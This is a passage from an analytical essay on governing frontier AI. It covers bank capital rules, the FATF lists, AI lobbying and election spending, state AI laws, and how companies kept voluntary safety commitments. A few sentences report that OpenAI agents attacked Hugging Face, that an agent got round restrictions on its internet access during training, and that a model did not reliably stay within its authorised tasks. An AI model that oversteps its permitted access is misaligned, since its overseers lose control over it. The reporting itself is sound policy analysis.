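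The Committee raised the requirements substantially but gave banks until 2019 to meet them in full. The long transition may have been a concession to lobbying or a precaution against another recession. The political scientist Kevin Young concluded in 2012 that the banks' access to the Committee had often given them less influence than critics assumed.

Banks had a second chance to oppose the standards when countries turned them into law. In 2023 American regulators proposed the last part of the package, which would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by about 16 per cent on average. Banks campaigned against it, including with television advertisements. In 2024 the Federal Reserve's head of supervision announced a plan to reduce the increase for the biggest banks to 9 per cent, but regulators had not adopted it when the administration changed. Britain then postponed its own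 version to 2027, partly because it did not know what the United States would do. An AI standard could break down in the same way if each government waited to see whether its main competitor would apply it.

### Lists that banks enforce

Banks have also helped to enforce international rules against governments. The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and its remit later grew to include terrorist financing. Its recommendations are not legally binding. The FATF assesses countries and publishes a "grey list" of those that have promised to correct serious weaknesses and a "black list" of those it considers most dangerous, such as North Korea and Iran.

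Banks can face heavy fines at home for handling criminal money, so they check payments from a listed country more closely. They may charge more for those payments or stop doing business there. Local firms then find it harder to borrow abroad or pay suppliers, and they press their government to get the country off the list.

The political scientist Julia Morse tested this explanation in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019). She found that after the FATF began a new listing procedure in 2010, listed countries were faster to criminalise terrorist financing in line with its recommendations, and international banks moved resources away from them. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing cuts the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP.

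The FATF doesn't list countries at random. Those with weak laws have more room to improve, and many were also under direct pressure from the United States. A new law doesn't necessarily reduce money laundering, since the police may ignore it. The lists can harm people who have done nothing wrong, for example when a bank closes a charity's account to avoid risk.

The pressure works best on countries that need foreign banks more than the banks need them. The United States has never been on the lists, although in 2016 the FATF gave it the lowest grade for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies. A list of countries with poor AI controls might influence a small state that wanted data centres but have little effect on the United States or China.

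### When firms accepted binding rules

Companies were most willing to accept binding rules when they could still sell something profitable, when their competitors faced the same limits, and when they would lose customers by staying outside the rules. There are too few cases here to tell how often each condition is enough.

| Industry | What firms could still sell | Rules for competitors | Cost of staying outside | Industry's position |
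|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC producers | Costlier substitutes | Global limits | Lost trade with members | Opposed, then supported |
| Chemical makers | Ordinary chemicals | Common inspections | Lost trade in some chemicals | Supported inspections |
| Drug makers | Ordinary medicines, with secrets at risk | Common inspections | No comparable trade penalty | Opposed routine visits |
| Shipowners | Transport with scarce, costly fuels | One global standard | Members can apply rules to ships in their ports | Divided |
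| Large banks | Loans, at lower returns on capital | Common minimum, uneven adoption | Foreign supervisors may restrict them | Wanted equal rules but resisted higher ones |

AI companies could probably accept testing and incident reporting, because they could go on selling their models. A cap on training is harder to accept. DuPont could replace one gas with another that did the same job, but a developer that must stop at a given level of ability has no permitted substitute for a more capable model. It could still earn money from specialised systems or from making existing models cheaper, but that might not satisfy investors who had paid for data centres in the hope of much more capable AI.

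Equal rules would matter most to companies that fear falling behind foreign rivals. Shipowners could see that other ships would face the same standard in the same ports. An American AI company would need similar confidence that Chinese developers were obeying the charter, so the problem of verification would arise again.

A market access condition could supply the remaining incentive, especially if the members bought a large share of the world's AI services. It would do little to restrain a company that sold mainly at home or a government that wanted a powerful system for its own armed forces.

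## Money and lobbying in the making of AI rules

Investors and technology companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars a year into AI, partly in the hope of creating systems that a strict charter would delay or forbid. They also spend money on politics. In the American elections of November 2026, one group of AI donors backed candidates who favoured light regulation, while another backed candidates who favoured more. Public records show fairly reliably how much these donors spent, but give little evidence of what the money changed.

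### What a binding limit would cost investors

In early 2026 Amazon told investors it expected about $200 billion of capital spending that year. Alphabet, which owns Google, expected $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta expected $115 billion to $135 billion. Much of this was for AI data centres, and Amazon and Alphabet later raised their planned spending. Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion the following February. Nvidia, which designs most of the advanced AI chips, was worth $1.2 trillion at the end of 2023 and about $6 trillion by October 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

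Such prices depend partly on products that don't exist yet. Suppose investors think a developer has a one-in-five chance of building a system that would raise its value to $300 billion, and that it will otherwise be worth $50 billion. Its expected value is then $100 billion. A testing rule that cost the developer $2 billion whether or not it built the system would reduce this to $98 billion. A rule that delayed the system by a year would leave the company worth about $92 billion, if investors discounted later profits by 15 per cent a year. A ban on the system would leave it worth $50 billion, the value of its existing business.

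But a ban could protect the existing business from competitors. If it raised the value of that business to $70 billion, the developer would lose $30 billion instead of $50 billion. An established company with a one-in-twenty chance of building the new system would gain, because it would be worth $62.5 billion without the ban and $70 billion with it. Two companies with similar products may therefore disagree about a rule, and a company may change its position as its prospects change.

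A company that has not yet built a data centre can respond to a limit by cancelling the project. Once it has bought the chips, it can still use them to run permitted models, but it may earn less than its lenders expected. Opposition to a cap on training is therefore likely to grow as companies build more data centres. A company that offers shares to the public in the United States must warn buyers of serious risks to its business, which could include a treaty under negotiation.

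### Governments as shareholders

Some governments have a direct financial interest in the companies that a charter would restrain. MGX, an investment company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Singapore's GIC co-led Anthropic's February 2026 funding round. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the September Call for stronger control of frontier models.

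Canada also signed it. On 29 October, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that his government would invest up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere, a Toronto developer that sells AI to businesses and governments. The investment is part of a funding round of up to C$7 billion, which would value the company at C$35.7 billion, according to Cohere (2026). At that valuation, the full investment would buy between 4 and 5 per cent of the company. The other investors include Nvidia and a fund owned by the Saudi state oil company, Aramco, according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*.

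Canada will pay Cohere in stages. In return, the company has promised to create at least 1,000 technical jobs, commit at least C$1.7 billion to computing infrastructure by 2030, and keep its headquarters in Canada (Global News' *Ottawa to invest up to $1.6B in Canadian AI firm Cohere*). It will also continue working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, said the investment gives Canada "a seat at the table to control and build this technology" (BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake in Canadian tech*). But he said in BetaKit's *Q&A* (2026) that Canadians should not expect to learn much more about the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the shares give the government any say over safety.

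In the repeated-game example, a reward from AI companies made a government more tempted to break an agreement. Profits on state-owned shares could have the same effect, depending on the rule. A cap on the largest training runs might help Cohere by restraining its bigger American rivals, but expensive tests for every developer would hurt it.

### Lobbying in Washington and Brussels

American companies must disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The three companies had spent roughly $37 million since the start of 2024, about half of it in 2026.

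The quarterly total is uncertain because the companies' own filings add up to only $5.79 million ($2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI). Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods. Both totals are small compared with the investments at stake, such as Amazon's original capital plan for 2026, which works out to about $23 million an hour.

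Older technology companies spend more on lobbying. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). In the first half of the year, Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, similar to earlier years, while Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million (digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*). These companies also lobby on other issues, so their totals overstate what they spend on AI safety.

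The filings list the subjects of lobbying as well as the amounts spent. Anthropic's subjects included export controls, children's safety online and a bill to make data-centre companies cover electricity costs that households now pay. OpenAI discussed cybersecurity tests for its most advanced models, safety oversight, and protection from competition law for rivals that share information. But Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a company that lists a bill does not have to disclose which parts it supports. OpenAI may therefore have wanted either stronger or weaker safety oversight.

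The largest technology companies spend more on lobbying in Brussels than any other sector. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, count every company and trade association that declares spending at least €1 million a year on lobbying in the European Union's register. The 173 they counted in 2026 declared a total of €381.75 million, almost 50 per cent more than the total in 2020 (LobbyControl's *REPORT LOBBY LEAGUE 2026* (2026)). The 23 biggest technology companies declared €73 million of that, led by Meta with just over €10 million, according to La Notizia's *Lobby Ue, un 2026 da record* (2026). These companies lobby on privacy, competition and advertising as well as AI.

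The EU register depends on what companies choose to declare. After the campaigners complained about errors in 2025, nine groups corrected their entries by almost €48 million in total. Money is also only one measure of access. Google, Apple and Amazon each meet EU officials more often than any European company does, according to a Financial Times analysis described in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026).

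### Two networks in one election

American law lets a super PAC, a type of political committee, spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, is a network of such committees. It supports light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

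The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave it $1 million. Anthropic has given millions to an associated nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that it not spend the money on elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Those donations may still free other donors' money for campaigns.

Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Tech Influence Watch, an independent tracker, counted $79 million from AI super PACs, but only in House and Senate races. That total excludes spending on state races, such as the more than $2 million the Leading the Future network spent on the race for governor of Florida.

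Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. In a Democratic primary for Congress in June, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future, which disliked the RAISE Act, had thus punished Bores for it without getting a nominee who opposed such laws.

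After the New York primary, OpenAI employees objected to Brockman's donations, and he dropped a plan to give another $25 million. Both networks then spent much less openly in close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sataua gives these results for some of the competitive ones on 3 November:

| Race | AI networks' spending | Result |
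|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) from Leading the Future's Republican arm and an allied committee | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,485 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) from Public First's Republican arm | Ricketts won |
| Florida, 25th House district | $259,574 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) from Leading the Future; $857,426 for Scott Singer (Republican) from Public First | Moskowitz won |
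| Montana, 1st House district | $590,428 for Aaron Flint (Republican) from Leading the Future | Flint lost |

Of the 48 congressional candidates that Leading the Future backed, 41 had won and two were in undecided races when NDTV Profit reported the results. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. These rates do not show that Leading the Future spent its money better, because it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. A group may support a likely winner to gain access after the election rather than to change the result. Researchers who compare treaty members with non-members face the same selection problem.

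The losses are also hard to interpret. Graham's defeat is striking because Donald Trump won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", so the donations may have hurt her. But *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats gained across the country and won control of Congress, so Graham might have lost even without any AI money.

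A donation also does not guarantee a vote. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal "guardrails". Byron Donalds, the Republican elected governor of Florida, supported state AI rules that the network's funders opposed. In October even Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Still, blocking a law takes far less political support than passing one. Forty-one senators can stop most bills by refusing to end debate, and a president can veto what passes. Thirty-four senators can block a treaty, so a network trying to keep the United States out of a charter would need fewer allies than one trying to defeat an ordinary AI law.

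### California's vetoed bill and what replaced it

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047. The final version covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down, and pay for a yearly outside audit. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage.

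OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, and legislators made several, including dropping a proposed state agency and limiting the state's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported the bill.

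Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by cost and computing power, although a smaller model used in a sensitive setting might be more dangerous. Companies had pressed him to veto the bill, as had some academics and prominent Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. It is unclear whether he would have signed it if the companies had not lobbied against it.

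He then asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower law by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It has no audit or shutdown requirement, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed.

New York followed in December 2025. Bores's RAISE Act had passed the legislature with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after agreeing on amendments that cut the maximum fine to $3 million and brought the law closer to California's. OpenAI and Anthropic said they supported the amended law but asked for a federal one.

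Companies accepted compulsory disclosure after some of them had defeated compulsory audits. Firms likewise accepted the Montreal Protocol and the chemical weapons treaty, whose rules left them something profitable to sell. Disclosure costs a large developer little, so company support for state laws is limited evidence of how companies would respond to an AI charter. Wiener won a seat in Congress in November 2026. Public First had given $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

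### The campaign to override state laws

In March 2025 OpenAI proposed that the federal government give AI companies regulatory relief, including relief from state laws, in return for their cooperation. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging senators to support the ban. Andreessen Horowitz wanted one national standard, arguing that small companies could not cope with fifty sets of rules. Amodei publicly opposed the ban because he thought it was too blunt while there was no federal standard.

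The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025, even though some of the world's richest companies had backed it and their Republican allies controlled the chamber. State officials from both parties had objected to the ban, as had child-safety groups and musicians who wanted protection from AI copies of their voices.

Supporters tried again that autumn but failed to attach a ban to the annual defence bill. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the justice department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of broadband funds. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so those laws stayed in force unless a court struck them down or Congress acted. After Congress refused, Trump gave companies part of what they had asked for, although he had his own reasons, including competition with China.

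Pre-emption could weaken or strengthen AI safety rules, depending on what replaced the state laws. A federal law that required testing would be stricter than SB 53. A federal law that banned state rules without replacing them would leave the United States with fewer laws it could use to carry out a charter.

### Europe postpones its high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit, were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital laws. The package became law in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027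 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl say the package closely matched what large American technology companies had asked for. The Brussels Times' *US tech giants allying with European far-right to strip back EU rules* reports that the two groups also found that Google, Microsoft and Meta had met more often with far-right members of the European Parliament beforehand. La Notizia reports that 114 companies and 9 civil-society organisations took part in the five consultations held to prepare the package.

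Companies asked for a delay to the high-risk duties and got one. But the Commission also had practical reasons to delay, because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late and several governments had not appointed regulators. European manufacturers and banks would also have had to meet these duties, so the delay benefited them as well as American developers. This delay did not apply to the separate duties for general-purpose models, which are closer to what a charter would cover.

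Copied wording is stronger evidence of influence than a match between what companies wanted and what governments did. In April 2026 Investigate Europe, a group of journalists, reported that the EU had copied text from industry proposals into rules that let data centres keep their environmental impact secret. Japan Today's *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026) reports that the Commission denied it. If the journalists are right, the companies wrote part of the rules, although officials might have chosen the same policy in their own words.

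### How companies gain influence without spending much

High spending can be a response to proposed regulation as well as a cause of its defeat. Members of the current US Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI, and companies would hire more lobbyists in response even if the lobbyists achieved nothing. Donors also often give to politicians who already agree with them. And if companies on both sides of a question spend heavily, the winning side will appear to have bought the outcome.

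Political scientists have separated some of these effects. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had a campaign group ask congressional offices to meet its members. Senior officials were three to four times as likely to meet them when the group described them as donors rather than local constituents. This is good evidence that donations buy access, but the experiment did not test whether access changed votes. In a 2009 study, Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 American policy issues and found that the side with more resources often failed to get its way, largely because existing policy is hard to change.

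Where no strict rule exists, an AI company that opposes one may only need to delay it. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about regulatory capture. They asked what outcomes would count as capture, which companies were seeking influence, and how. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals.

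Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten mentioned industry's influence on academic research through money and contacts, and nine mentioned companies' control of information that regulators need. Seven mentioned the prestige of AI companies, which may lead officials to defer to them, and seven mentioned influence over the media. Much of this influence would not appear in lobbying disclosures.

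The interviews record the beliefs of 17 well-placed people in one country, too few to show how common each practice is. These experts may also have noticed visible companies more than quiet ones. But their concern about information is plausible. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is prone to regulatory capture because it changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and those firms know far more than the officials who regulate them.

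An international inspectorate could depend even more on company expertise than a national regulator does, because it would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists and also satisfy governments that own shares in developers or want them to succeed.

### When companies ask for regulation

Some companies have supported rules. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's September 2026 call to pace the frontier, and OpenAI called that month for mandatory national AI safety rules. Anthropic has supported state laws and funded a group that campaigns for stricter ones. Even Leading the Future says it wants a federal standard, although a light one.

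These executives may be worried. They see their systems' failures before anyone else does, and OpenAI made its call two months after its own agents attacked Hugging Face. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to competitors, so a worried executive would have good reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone.

The other interpretation is that established companies want rules their competitors can't afford. The numerical example at the start of this section shows how a company could profit from a ban if it expected to be overtaken. Companies may also support national rules to escape stricter state ones. In 2023, Altman recommended a licensing agency to the Senate. OpenAI later objected to SB 1047, arguing that regulation should be federal. In 2025, with no federal rule in prospect, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before the release of powerful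 models would be disastrous.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, but it argues that technology companies have rarely lobbied for new barriers of this kind in recent decades, preferring to exploit existing rules. The paper's greater concern is that teachers, doctors, lawyers and other groups might use a regulator to protect themselves from AI.

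A company can support a rule both to gain an advantage and because it worries about safety, and a rule that helps its sponsor may still be a good one. DuPont wanted a market for its CFC substitutes, and the ozone layer benefited. Which motive is stronger matters more when negotiators settle the details, because a company mainly seeking an advantage would try to shape them differently from one mainly worried about safety.

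A company that wanted to burden newcomers would try to remove exemptions for small developers. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and Anthropic endorsed it with that threshold in place, which is some evidence that Anthropic wasn't trying to shut out start-ups. The threshold is weaker evidence about rivalry among large companies, since they all have to comply.

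The limits a company supports can also indicate how committed it is to regulation. A leading company loses little by supporting a cap that stops others from catching up, but it gives up more if the cap applies to its own next model. Agreeing to audits is a harder test than publishing plans, because outsiders might find something the company would rather hide. Lobbyists' written proposals would show whether a company that supports strict rules in public was asking for exceptions in private, but American lobbying disclosures do not include those proposals.

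OpenAI's request for protection from competition law is ambiguous in the same way. Companies that agreed to train more slowly could be breaking the law, even if safety was their only reason. But if legislators wrote the protection too broadly, it might also let companies fix prices or divide up customers. A narrow exemption, limited to safety information and open to inspection by regulators, would serve a sincere company almost as well as a broad one.

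Supporting a treaty would demand more of AI companies than writing an essay or backing a state disclosure law. When the US Senate considered the Chemical Weapons Convention, the chemical industry lobbied for it even though it would send foreign inspectors into the industry's own plants. AI companies could likewise lobby for a charter that gave inspectors access to their data centres and limited the models they hoped to sell next.

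## How AI promises made since 2023 have been kept

Since 2023, AI companies have made safety promises to governments, and governments have made them to one another. Nearly all are voluntary, so the record mostly shows what happens when breaking a promise carries no legal penalty. The main exceptions are a Council of Europe treaty and the European Union's AI Act.

### The White House commitments of 2023

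In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, protecting the files that make up a finished model and reporting publicly on what their models could do. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined a year later. Some of the promises called for outside oversight, but O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the companies had not specified who would audit them or hold them accountable.

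In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that made the commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

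The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI did best, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3 per cent), and Apple did worst, meeting four (13.3 per cent). Results for individual promises varied even more:

| Promise | Companies with public evidence of keeping it |
|---|---|
| Report what models can do | 16 of 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Share information with governments | 2 of 16 |
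| Test for all the risks named in the commitments | 2 of 16 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |

Every company described what its models could do, which also helps to sell them. Companies did worst on protecting model files from theft, averaging 17 per cent. The paper's results section gives 22.9 per cent, but that must be a mistake. Eleven companies scored zero and none met all three indicators, so the average could not have exceeded 21 per cent.

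These scores measure what companies disclosed rather than what they did. Companies had promised to publish reports on their models, but not to prove that they kept their other commitments. A company may also have good reasons to hide its security measures. The scoring was sometimes generous too. Meta received a point for protecting children because it worked with a child-safety organisation, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

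The first seven signatories averaged 69.0 per cent, compared with 44.6 per cent for the eight that joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores have the same selection problem as studies of treaties, and do not show whether the promises changed what any company did.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made a more specific promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework setting out how it would measure severe risks and at what threshold it would consider them intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its threshold, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK government. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

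Outsiders could easily check this promise, because a company had either published a framework or not. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found in the month of the deadline that most of the original signatories had not fully kept it. Twelve companies had frameworks by May, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025).

The number of signatories that had kept the promise was still 12 at the end of the year. In its list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, named six signatories with no framework. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework was for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight signatories that had not kept the promise. All three Chinese signatories, MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, were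 among them, but so were five of the other 17, including Mistral, the leading French developer.

A published framework may also promise very little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so many of the gaps were avoidable.

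Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Several measured a model's risk relative to competitors' models, so if one company lowered its standards, others could lower theirs without breaking their own frameworks. Companies had also weakened some commitments in revisions without clearly explaining why.

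The low scores partly reflect a demanding benchmark. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, and one of the study's researchers had helped write the risk management proposal that the criteria are based on. Stelling and colleagues also judged companies only on what they wrote. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* points out that outsiders often cannot tell whether companies follow their frameworks, and recommends independent reviews. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had already promised to commission such reviews.

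California's SB 53 gives AI developers' safety frameworks some legal force, because the state can fine a large developer for violating its own. It is unclear what would count as a violation. The law could also encourage vaguer promises, since the state would struggle to fine a company for skipping a step it had only said it "may consider".

### A withdrawn pledge and several pauses

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Seoul promise contains no such exception, although it lets each company set the threshold at which it would have to stop.

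The prisoner's dilemma helps explain why a pledge of this kind is hard to keep. A company that stops while its rivals continue receives S, the lowest payoff, and the public may gain little if the rivals build an equally dangerous model. The change is therefore better evidence of how Anthropic would act alone than of whether it would respect a limit that also bound its competitors.

Companies did pause some work later in 2026. In August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's own framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. For two weeks it also stopped part of its reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. Its largest planned training run of this kind remained on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training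 for several weeks.

In September an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on its internet access during training. OpenAI then announced a much wider pause, covering training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate other software. It also shelved the October release of a new version of Astra that did not reliably stay within its authorised tasks.

These decisions probably delayed both companies and cost them money, and OpenAI's August pause suggests that a threshold set in advance can influence what a developer does. But each company decided for itself what to stop and which safeguards were good enough for it to resume. The pauses also followed the Hugging Face attack and other incidents that made the danger hard to ignore. A cap on training would have to restrain, possibly for years, companies that had suffered no such incident.

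### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 gives outsiders a larger role than most company frameworks. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists the accord's four layers of oversight. A company would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and prevent them from hacking other systems, and an internal team would check that these controls worked. An independent auditor or evaluator would make its own assessment, and an independent committee of the board would oversee the whole arrangement.

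Much of the pact's wording is weak. For example, its signatories "believe each company should implement" the four layers. Security agreements between companies and the US committee that reviews foreign investment must by law be effective, verifiable and enforceable. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, written by someone who negotiated such agreements for the committee, argues that any government lawyer would delete "believe" and "should" from one, because nobody could prove that a company had broken a promise phrased that way.

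The Accord ends more firmly, with the companies stating that they "are committed to doing this" whether or not the law requires it, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But they face no penalty if they don't. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor, and none of the four layers requires it to publish the auditor's findings.

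The companies and administration officials set dates at a meeting on 3 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026. Each should have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" for a board committee to review its compliance by the same date. These dates make missed promises easier to spot, provided someone discloses what each company has done.

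In August the administration, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others discussed a voluntary framework for testing models, but the administration did not publish it, according to Fortune (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organisation, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. If the rules are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken them.

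### Declarations between governments

The first global AI safety summit met at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. They agreed to cooperate on understanding the risks but accepted no limits on development.

Six months after the Bletchley summit, governments made a more demanding promise in Seoul. According to the UK government, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including the point at which a model's abilities would be dangerous without safeguards. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China did not sign the leaders' declaration in Seoul. China did sign the statements at Bletchley and at the Paris summit in February 2025.

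Sixty-one states signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain did not, according to tv3.lt's *Paryžiaus viršūnių susitikime dėl DI raginama kurti atvirą ir etišką dirbtinį intelektą*. The statement called for AI to be open, inclusive, ethical and safe, principles so broad that states can easily support them and would find them hard to break.

Governments kept some of their early promises. Several created or expanded public institutes that test models, and an international group of scientists published the AI safety report that the Bletchley summit had commissioned. This work costs little compared with limiting a national AI industry. The Seoul thresholds would have required more, because governments would have had to agree on which models were too dangerous to release without safeguards. The declaration that Emmanuel Macron later arranged in Paris still did not include them.

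### The Paris Call

Macron's declaration, the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, is unusual because both governments and companies signed it. The official text in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia). Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six states and ten companies, including Sakana AI.

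Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, and to maintain ways of shutting down models under their control, even during training and internal use. The shutdown promise is relevant to the July attack on Hugging Face. Governments promised confidential channels for employees to report serious risks without retaliation. All the signatories agreed to publish their evaluation findings in a standard format, apart from sensitive information.

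Some duties depend heavily on how signatories interpret them. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in keeping with existing practices. Signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, which requires little where an authority has none. They also recognise the value of better reporting of serious incidents and of exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperating on them would help.

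The Paris Call sets no deadlines or penalties. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked enforcement power, and Stanciuc points out that it contains no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. According to its text, the call builds on the Seoul commitments, but one signatory, Mistral, had not published its Seoul framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline.

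### American and Chinese understandings

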